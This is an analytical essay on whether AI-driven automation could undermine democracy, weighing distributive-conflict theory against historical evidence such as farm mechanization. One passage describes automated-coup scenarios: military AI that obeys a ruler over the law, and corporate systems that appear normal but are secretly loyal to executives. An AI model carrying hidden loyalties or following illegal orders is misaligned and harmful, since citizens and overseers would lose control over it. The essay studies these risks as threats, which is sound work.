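Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Robinson and Simon Johnson, has warned several times this year about AI and democracy. In February he said that "U.S. democracy is not going to survive" if the country continues to destroy jobs and increase inequality (Angelo 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail' warns U.S. democracy won't survive…*). In August he said he doubts a liberal democracy could exist if 50 to 70 percent of people were jobless and felt dispensable (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

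In Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, ordinary people lose faith in liberal democracy. He is not applying the 2006 model, in which the poor always gain from democracy and it ends because the rich take it away from them. According to *Could AI help remake liberal democracy* (2026), he says that liberal democracy was popular because "it delivered what people wanted", and that it then stopped doing so. According to Dizikes's summary of the book in *Retooling to help democracy revive* (2026), computers replaced many well-paid workers without a college degree, most of the new jobs went to graduates, and a stranded working class turned away from democratic institutions.

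Acemoglu also thinks that higher wages alone would not win these workers back, because they want politicians who share their concerns and values. In the 2006 model, people care only about income. His current view is closer to Rau and Stokes's explanation of democratic erosion, in which people who feel left behind stop minding when a leader attacks the courts.

Acemoglu's earlier paper *Harms of AI* (2021) is closer to the idea of a struggle for power. It argues that companies and governments are developing AI in ways that strengthen them against workers and citizens, though Acemoglu saw no conclusive evidence that serious harm was imminent. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, combine this concern with the one about public discontent. They expect inequality to weaken democracy by giving the rich more political influence and making everyone else angrier, and they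 expect weaker democracy to make inequality harder to reduce.

Acemoglu's remedy, which he defends in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), is AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The 2006 model would also support that policy, but on the grounds that workers whom employers still need can still go on strike.

Other recent work does use the older theory. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a working paper on why capitalism has outlived many predictions of its end, argues that elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolution. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards. They gradually get used to being poorer, so the danger passes after roughly four to nine years. This may be one reason why threats of revolution fade, as Acemoglu and Robinson say they do. Ova adds that personalized media make revolt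 less likely, because people reading separate feeds can't see how many others are angry, as they could in a crowded square.

If Ova's model is right, sudden mass unemployment would be most dangerous to rulers in the first few years, and rulers who got through them could stop making concessions. Ova does not apply the model to AI. The model's claim that fear of revolution sets the level of redistribution is hard to believe. In 2019, taxes and transfers lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.505 to 0.395 in the United States and from 0.512 to 0.273 in Finland. For the claim to be true, Finland's rulers would have to face a much greater threat of revolution than American rulers.

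### The forecasts in the worked example

The earlier three-country example shows which parts of the model these forecasts change. In the middle country, the rich earn 30 percent of national income, and a revolution would destroy 28 percent of that income. The rich democratize because democracy costs them 15.6 percent of their income, while repression would cost them 30 percent. Each row of the table changes only one thing in this example.

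| Effect of AI | Change in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repression gets cheaper | It costs the rich 10% of their income | The rich repress |
| Revolution becomes more destructive | It would destroy 35% of national income | The poor pose no threat, so the rich concede nothing |
| The rich own more of the economy | They earn 50% of national income, and democracy would cost them 37.5% of it | The rich repress |
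| Taxes do less damage | Each tax rate wastes half as much, and democracy would cost the rich 31.3% | The rich repress |
| Coups get cheaper in an existing democracy | A coup costs the rich less than 15.6% | A coup pays, unless voters agree to lower taxes |

This country is in the narrow range of inequality where the rich democratize, so almost any change will stop them from doing so. The direction of each result is therefore more informative than the size of the change that produces it.

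It is unclear whether AI would make a revolution more destructive. Owners might be able to disable their machines, or rebels might wreck the data centres. If a revolution destroyed 35 percent of income, a poor person would have 72.2 afterwards, compared with 77.8 now, and so would not revolt. But robots might keep working for whoever captured them. If a revolution destroyed only 20 percent of income, the poor would want one even if they already had the vote. The rich would then have to rely on force, and the outcome would depend on whether repression was cheap enough.

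The model has no separate term for strikes. The nearest equivalent is the repression cost, which includes the output employers lose when workers respond to a crackdown by staying home. If machines do the work, that part of the cost disappears, even if the police are no more effective.

The last row of the table is the relevant one for the United States or Western Europe. If a coup would cost the rich between 7.8 and 15.6 percent of their income, voters can prevent it by accepting lower taxes. Below 7.8 percent, no promise of lower taxes is enough, because the rich expect voters to keep that promise only half the time. Loyal automated forces could push the cost well below 7.8 percent.

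Boix's point about mobile wealth works in the opposite direction. If AI fortunes were so easy to move abroad that a tax at any given rate wasted twice as much as before, voters would choose a lower tax. Democracy would then cost the rich only 7.8 percent, so a coup that cost them 10 percent would not be worth it.

### How much value labour has lost so far

The available figures show only a small loss of jobs to AI. American companies reported 1.2 million layoffs in 2025, 58 percent more than in 2024, according to Angelo. AI directly accounted for a little over 50,000 of them, or about 4 percent. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed.

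Young people may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported the same month that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

In the model, the distribution of income matters more than the number of layoffs. Boix cites estimates that labour's share of American national income fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent, and that labour's share fell by 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. Dizikes reports that the richest 1 percent's share of American income has risen from 10 to nearly 20 percent since about 1980. If that 1 percent are the rich in the model, democracy cost them about 8 percent of their income around 1980 and costs them about 18 percent now. Most of these changes happened before modern AI, so inequality can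 rise a lot while employers still need nearly everyone.

Workers can also lose leverage without losing their jobs. About a third of American workers belonged to a union just after the Second World War, and Boix puts the figure in 2021 at around 10 percent.

### Forecasts that need little or none of the theory

An automated military coup is the clearest example of a forecast that doesn't depend on distributive conflict. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how one could happen. A government might train military AI systems to obey the president instead of the law. A company might build systems that seem to work normally but are secretly loyal to its executives. Or an attacker might hack into many military systems at once.

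A coup plotter today has to persuade officers to join in and other units to stay out of the way. The plotter in these scenarios needs very few people, so it doesn't matter whether soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. His views on taxes don't matter either. He might want power for its own sake, or seize it because he thinks a rival is about to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who lose nothing to redistribution have no reason to stage a coup, however little it would cost them, but in these scenarios they might stage one for either of these other reasons.

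*Polarization by Design* (2025) models another route, in which elites need majority support and AI makes it cheaper to change people's opinions. The elites then have an incentive to keep the public divided, although competition between rival elites can reverse this. The model doesn't depend on fear of a revolt, but it does assume that elites still need votes.

The table sorts the forecasts by which parts of distributive-conflict theory they need.

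| Forecast | Why democracy weakens | Needs fear of revolt? | Needs fear of redistribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation ends the elites' reasons to share power | Elites can refuse concessions that now cost them more | Yes | Yes |
| Von Knebel, economic route | Voters cost elites more and are no longer useful to them | No | Yes |
| Von Knebel, military route | Rulers need fewer soldiers and can repress cheaply | Partly | No |
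| Boix, on poorer countries | Stagnation and inequality raise tensions, and surveillance helps rulers | Partly | Yes |
| *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* | Citizens can no longer make refusal costly | Partly | No |
| Bell and Korinek | The rich gain influence and the public grows discontented | No | Partly |
| Acemoglu's 2026 warnings | Workers lose faith in democracy | No | No |
| *Polarization by Design* | Elites can divide the public cheaply | No | No |
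| 80,000 Hours, automated coup | A small group commands loyal machines | No | No |

Some writers combine several of these arguments. 80,000 Hours, for example, also suggests that governments would have less reason to serve their citizens if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Rulers could stop needing the public in this way even if an automated coup were impossible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes preserving some of the public's leverage by giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or rent out. Citizens could then withhold it, much as workers can withhold their labour. But workers don't need the government's permission to stay at home, whereas a ruler with loyal automated forces could seize the data centres and cancel the keys. The proposal therefore faces the same commitment problem as a promise of future payments.

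## How much weight the forecasts can bear

Forecasts based on distributive-conflict theories depend on at least one of four claims about democracy. Writers often combine these claims, but some have much better evidence than others.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Democracy arises only where the poor threaten their rulers | False for recent decades |
| A threat from below is one important route to democracy | Well supported |
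| Fear of popular resistance keeps existing democracies alive | Largely untested |
| Rulers share power because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight | Sometimes true, but the same need has also led to repression |

### What closing one route to democracy would do

A threat from below can't be necessary for democracy, because it was absent or marginal in many of the third-wave transitions. A defender of the theory could limit the claim to early Europe, where the evidence for fear of revolt is strongest, but would then have to explain why evidence from countries like Denmark in 1848 should apply to a country with advanced AI.

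The evidence is much stronger for the claim that a threat from below is one important route to democracy. Strikes helped bring down dictators in Argentina and Poland, and revolutions abroad made European rulers more willing to extend the vote. If AI made revolt hopeless, fewer dictatorships would probably become democracies.

How rare democracy would become also depends on how often democracies break down. If both rates stay constant, the share of countries that are democratic eventually settles at

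transition rate / (transition rate + breakdown rate).

The rates in this table are invented, to show how the two interact.

| | Transitions per year | Breakdowns per year | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3% | 1% | 75% |
| AI prevents a third of transitions | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| AI prevents 55 percent of transitions | 1.35% | 1% | 57% |
| AI triples breakdowns but prevents no transitions | 3% | 3% | 50% |

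In the table, losing more than half of all transitions does less harm than tripling the number of breakdowns. The table also assumes that a dictatorship no longer at risk of revolt never democratizes another way, which is probably too pessimistic. For people who already live in a democracy, the breakdown rate matters most, and the forecasts have much less evidence about it.

### Whether fear of resistance protects democracies

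Most democratic breakdowns since 1980 were not attempts by elites to stop redistribution. But this finding is about motives, and fear of resistance could restrain people whatever their motives. A general who wants a bigger budget might decide against a coup because he expects a nationwide strike. Researchers can't count the coups that fear prevented.

Some failed dictatorships suggest that resistance can matter. In Thailand, the 1991 coup provoked mass opposition, including from groups that represented the poor, and according to Haggard and Kaufman this opposition later helped to restore democracy. In Bolivia, working-class protests ended García Meza's dictatorship after two years. These outcomes may have discouraged plotters elsewhere, but the prospect of protest didn't deter the Thai and Bolivian officers. People also don't always want to resist, and most poor Peruvians supported Fujimori.

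*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes a "protective belt" around democracy, made up of strong civil society, the rule of law and established political parties. It argues that these institutions depend on the underlying distribution of power. A court can order a president to leave office, for example, but officials and soldiers have to carry out the order. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, the order would have little effect unless the machines followed it.

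This is plausible, but testing it would require a list of attempted takeovers that includes failures, with information on how easily people in each country could strike or refuse orders. Haggard and Kaufman's list of reversions contains only successes.

Statistical research by Boese and colleagues, cited by von Knebel, suggests that resistance often fails even now. They found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have started to become more autocratic. Economic development made this process less likely to start but did not protect against breakdown afterwards. By contrast, only one of the 22 eroding countries on Rau and Stokes's list had become an autocracy by 2020, presumably because the two studies define decline and breakdown differently. If Boese and colleagues are right, citizens who can still strike and refuse orders already lose most of these struggles, so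 there is less protection for AI to remove.

### When rulers need people and repress them anyway

The claim that rulers depend on people's cooperation can hold without any conflict over redistribution. Niger's civil servants could bring the government to a halt whatever they thought about taxes. European rulers who needed mass armies had a reason to offer soldiers the vote even if the soldiers posed no threat to them.

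Rulers depended on peasants for thousands of years without giving them a vote. Those who need other people's work have reason to bargain if the workers can leave or refuse together, but otherwise they have reason to use coercion. Landlords often chose coercion. After the American Civil War, landowners in the South fought to keep former slaves from voting. They also opposed public spending on schools and welfare, because it would have given workers a way to live without working for them.

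So a machine that replaces workers could make their employers less hostile to democracy, which is the opposite of what the AI forecasts expect.

### What happened when landlords bought tractors

Samuels and Thomson (2020), in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, tested this idea by studying the mechanization of farming. They argue that landowners supported dictatorship largely because it kept wages low and tied workers to the land. Landowners with tractors have few workers to control, so they have less reason to care whether those workers can vote.

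Mechanization could be very fast. California had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961. By 1967 it had 1,000, and they harvested about 80 percent of the tomato acreage. In Malaysia, machines harvested none of the rice in 1970 and more than 80 percent by 1980. Nearly everyone who had picked tomatoes or cotton by hand in these areas lost that work.

But the owners kept their land. Across countries, changes in the number of tractors were almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with changes in the concentration of landholding. Farming is a useful comparison for AI because landowners needed fewer workers while land stayed about as unequally distributed as before.

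Samuels and Thomson measured mechanization by the number of tractors per hectare of arable land, on a logarithmic scale. They measured democracy with Polity scores and two indices from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects experts' ratings of political institutions. Their data run from 1930 to 2009, with most observations between 1960 and 2000. They tested whether a country became more democratic as it acquired more tractors, and left a five-year gap between the two measurements to reduce the chance that democracy had caused the mechanization.

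The table shows how much democracy changed, in standard deviations, when tractors rose by one standard deviation. Every estimate allows for lasting differences between countries.

| Measure of democracy | Other controls | Change in democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | None | 0.44 |
| Polity | National income, democracy in the region | About 0.3 |
| Polity | Same, plus worldwide changes in each year | 0.22 |
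| Polity | National income, democracy in the region, family farms | 0.19 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | National income, democracy in the region | 0.19 |
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | National income, democracy in the region | 0.25 |

The largest estimate equals 16 points on a Polity scale rescaled to 0–100. But tractors and democracy both spread around the world during the same decades, so it is important to control for worldwide changes. With that control, the Polity result remains statistically significant, but neither V-Dem result is significant at the 5 percent level. Adding tractors to income and regional democracy also raises the explained share of the changes within countries only from 32 to 33 percent.

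The authors describe their evidence as correlational and "preliminary", and they have no direct measure of what landowners wanted. They did have a more direct measure of how much farming relied on hired labour, the share of families who worked in agriculture without owning land, but it had only a small and statistically insignificant relationship with democracy. If landowners' need for workers were the main link between tractors and democracy, that relationship should have been stronger, although the measure covers far fewer countries. Adding the measure to the analysis reduced the estimated effect of tractors, which the authors take as support for their argument.

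Distributive-conflict theory could also explain the correlation between farm mechanization and democracy. Tractors pushed farmworkers into cities, where they could organize more easily, so democracy might have spread because rulers had more to fear from the poor. Samuels and Thomson argue nearly the reverse, that mechanization left rural workers too weak to worry landowners. The main tests do not control for urban growth, so they cannot rule out the distributive-conflict explanation.

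The American South gives some support to their account. The political scientist Robert Mickey, whom they cite, found that mechanized cotton farming "attenuated the ferocity" of landowners' opposition to democratic rights, though it did not turn them into supporters of civil rights. In Germany before the First World War, landowners who were short of workers supported electoral reform even though they still needed labour, because keeping workers on the land by force had become too expensive. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about repression costs.

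This evidence suggests that landlords who needed fewer workers probably resisted democracy less, but it can't show how much this affected whether their countries became democratic.

### Why AI may not work like a tractor

When landowners stopped opposing democracy, it mattered because other people were still demanding it. The economy depended on workers and the urban middle class, so they kept whatever leverage their jobs gave them. Full automation would leave no large group whose work anyone needed.

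Many displaced farmworkers could also look for work in a city. They lost their leverage over the landlord, but they could earn a wage and didn't have to live on his taxes. If AI did every job, most people would have to live on transfers or on income from property. The owners would have less reason to want a dictatorship because they would have no workers to control, but they would have more to fear from voters. The tractor study provides little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

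Mechanized farms still needed some skilled workers, which gave landowners a reason to accept public spending on schools and roads. Partial automation might have a similar effect, and in 2021 Boix thought it more likely than full automation. In his scenario of full automation, this reason disappears too.

AI also differs from tractors in that a government could use it both to replace workers and to watch or suppress them. Japan's farmers had three million tractors by 1970, but a few companies or governments might own most of the world's advanced AI. Boix is unsure whether ownership would concentrate this way, because if AI made machines very cheap, ordinary people could own automated workshops.

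Once machines arrived on the Malaysian rice farms, landowners had less reason to repress their workers, but also less reason to look after them. They stopped serving a midday meal, handing out gifts and holding a feast at the end of the harvest. Some forced tenants off the land to farm it themselves.

### Whether the elite-led routes would stay open

If democracy often came without a threat from below, removing that threat does not by itself end democracy. The causes that made a country democratic may also have little to do with what keeps it democratic. Argentina's generals gave up power after losing a war, and the country has stayed democratic since then without another defeat. Anyone who wants to stop routine elections also has to overcome the politicians and officials whose careers depend on them.

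A forecaster can reply that AI might remove some of the causes of elite-led transitions. Stroessner fell in Paraguay because his second in command turned against him and had soldiers who would follow. A ruler whose automated forces obey only him would not have to fear a deputy doing this. Foreign pressure worked best on poor countries that needed aid, and a dictatorship with its own AI-run economy might not need aid.

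Tom Davidson, who studies the governance of advanced AI, raises a related concern in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS). He thinks self-improving AI systems could compress decades of technological progress into a few years and concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree. Rival elites might then have little time to notice that one group was pulling ahead, let alone unite against it.

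But AI could also divide elites. Several companies might control competing systems, and a government might fight with them over who gives the orders. Even if an army is loyal to its ruler, elites could still fight over who inherits it. Stroessner's colleagues turned on him partly because he was 76, and an ageing ruler with a robot army would have the same problem unless he could pass control to a chosen successor before anyone objected.

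Rulers who expect to win might even be more willing to hold elections. The Kuomintang opened Taiwan's political system because it expected to do well, and AI could give other ruling parties similar confidence by helping them monitor and shape opinion. Some lists of democratic transitions might count such elections even if they changed little about who governs. However, Cape Verde's rulers also expected to win, and they lost.

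### If organization was the missing condition

Threats from below may lead to democracy only where poorer people can organize, as Haggard and Kaufman suspect. Workers in a large factory can do this more easily than farmhands or street traders, because they share an employer, see each other every day and can form a union.

If distributive-conflict theories work only where people are organized, we can learn little about how well they work there from their failures in many poor countries. AI could then do the most damage in industrial countries, where strikes and unions have had the most influence. With this extra condition, the theories explain fewer past transitions, but they give forecasters more reason to worry about a technology that removes the condition.

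Boix explains how AI might do this without replacing any workers. People are more willing to join a demonstration if they expect many others to come. A government that can find the organizers early can arrest a few of them and prevent the crowd from forming. Arresting a few people is easier than firing on a crowd and less likely to provoke a backlash. By 2017, China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn the features of passers-by into data. Digital tools also help protesters coordinate, but Boix reports little evidence that they have helped opposition movements democratize authoritarian countries.

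Some organizations turn against the people who created them. Governments in Latin America sponsored many of the unions that later led protests against dictators in Argentina, Bolivia and Peru. AI may also create new opponents by ending the careers of lawyers and other graduates. They would have contacts and skills that most farm labourers lacked, and lawyers such as Robespierre, Lenin and Castro led major revolutions. But leaders need followers who can put pressure on the government, and unemployed followers can't do that by striking.

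This reply is also weaker for dictatorships than it seems, because rulers may feel safe enough to hold elections when the poor are disorganized. If AI weakens unions and parties, it could make revolts less likely but also make some rulers less afraid of elections.

### Economies that no longer need workers

Nearly every ruler in the third-wave cases still needed people to farm, run offices and staff the army, even where nobody threatened a revolt. The elite-led transitions therefore show that democracy can arise without a threat from below, but not that it can arise or last when rulers don't need people's cooperation. Counting more transitions from the same period would not settle whether it can, because nearly all of those rulers needed it too.

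Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Von Knebel cites research in which oil-based economies that tried democracy were more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. This supports the claim that rulers share power with people they need. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil states also need police officers, soldiers and many workers, often from abroad, so they only partly resemble a fully automated economy.

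There are no past cases of an economy without workers, which weakens both sides' arguments. Critics can't settle whether democracy would survive full automation by citing the third wave, and neither can forecasters by citing strikes in Poland or riots in England. The forecast for such an economy rests mostly on general reasoning about what rulers would want and what could stop them.

### How much a loss of trust should change a forecast

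A simple calculation shows how doubts about a theory should affect a forecast that uses it. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that after full automation, a rich democracy has a 0.6 chance of collapsing within fifty years if distributive-conflict theory is right, and a 0.2 chance if it is wrong. Someone who gives the theory a probability of 0.8 should put the chance of collapse at

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

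If the historical evidence lowers that person's trust in the theory to 0.3, the chance becomes

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The forecast falls by 20 percentage points, but a 32 percent chance of losing democracy is still alarming. Even someone with no trust in the theory would put the chance at 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on what other causes of collapse are possible. In the second row of the table below, a small group could seize power with loyal machines whether or not the theory is right, so the chance of collapse if the theory is wrong is 0.5. In the third row, AI also prevents people from organizing, which raises the chance of collapse if the theory is right to 0.8.

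| Assumption | Forecast with trust of 0.8 | Forecast with trust of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Automated coups are possible in any case | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| AI also prevents people from organizing | 0.68 | 0.38 |

If automated coups are a serious danger whether or not distributive-conflict theories are right, losing trust in those theories barely changes the forecast. Finding out whether a military AI system would obey an illegal order is then much more useful than arguing about nineteenth-century suffrage.

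Whether trust should fall as far as 0.3 depends on which version of the theory is being tested. By Bayes' rule, a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 requires evidence about nine times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right. The third-wave transitions are easily strong enough evidence against the claim that democracy always requires a threat from below. They are not strong enough against the weaker claim that such threats are one important route to democracy, and should probably raise trust in it. A forecaster who uses a single number for "the theory" therefore has to decide which version the forecast relies on.

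### What sharing AI's gains would protect against

A popular proposal is to share the wealth from AI widely, so that most people have a stake in the new economy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this could work like land reform, making incomes more equal before voters set the tax and so giving the rich less reason to stage a coup.

Most of the democratic breakdowns between 1980 and 2000 had causes other than conflict over redistribution. Even a scheme that resolved every such conflict would have addressed only about a third to a half of the breakdowns, including the populist takeovers, where better treatment of the poor might have helped. It would do little about people with other motives, such as the Thai officers who resented their commanders or an executive who wants to rule.

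Sharing can also provoke the people who have to pay for it. Suppose AI triples national income from 100 to 300, and a sharing scheme lowers the share of the rich from 50 to 40 percent. Their income still rises from 50 to 120. If they care mainly about living well, they may accept this. But a coup that let them keep half of the larger economy would give them 150, minus the cost of the coup. It would leave them richer than sharing if it cost them less than 30, and automation could make that cost low.

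The better argument for sharing wealth is its possible effect on voters. Rau and Stokes argue that inequality may make voters more tolerant of leaders who attack courts and elections. A fairer distribution might make such leaders less attractive, even if it did nothing to calm the rich. But it wouldn't be complete protection, since Morales in Bolivia and Correa in Ecuador weakened democracy while incomes became more equal.

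The form of sharing also matters. Boix prefers "universal basic capital" to a universal basic income. Everyone would receive some capital at birth and, from adulthood, could spend only the returns. A tax on robots could pay for it. He objects that a basic income might discourage work and schooling, let employers pay lower wages, and anger voters who have permanent jobs. Most of these objections would no longer apply if there were no jobs, but capital would still have an advantage, because a government can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate everyone's property.

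A ruler with loyal automated forces could still confiscate people's share, so they may need to secure it, and limits on who commands those forces, while they still have leverage. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, an article about AI that could do most human work, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI governance researcher Miranda Bogen expect popular resistance as the technology disrupts people's lives. If they are right, the public's threat to rulers could grow before automation makes it ineffective. That would be a good time to demand lasting institutions instead of promises, which is what people with temporary power should do according to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

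Generous payments without political power could even help to produce the contented, stable dictatorships that von Knebel warns about. Their subjects could be comfortable, but they would have no way to insist on the payments if their rulers stopped them, just as the Malaysian farmworkers had no way to insist on the meal.
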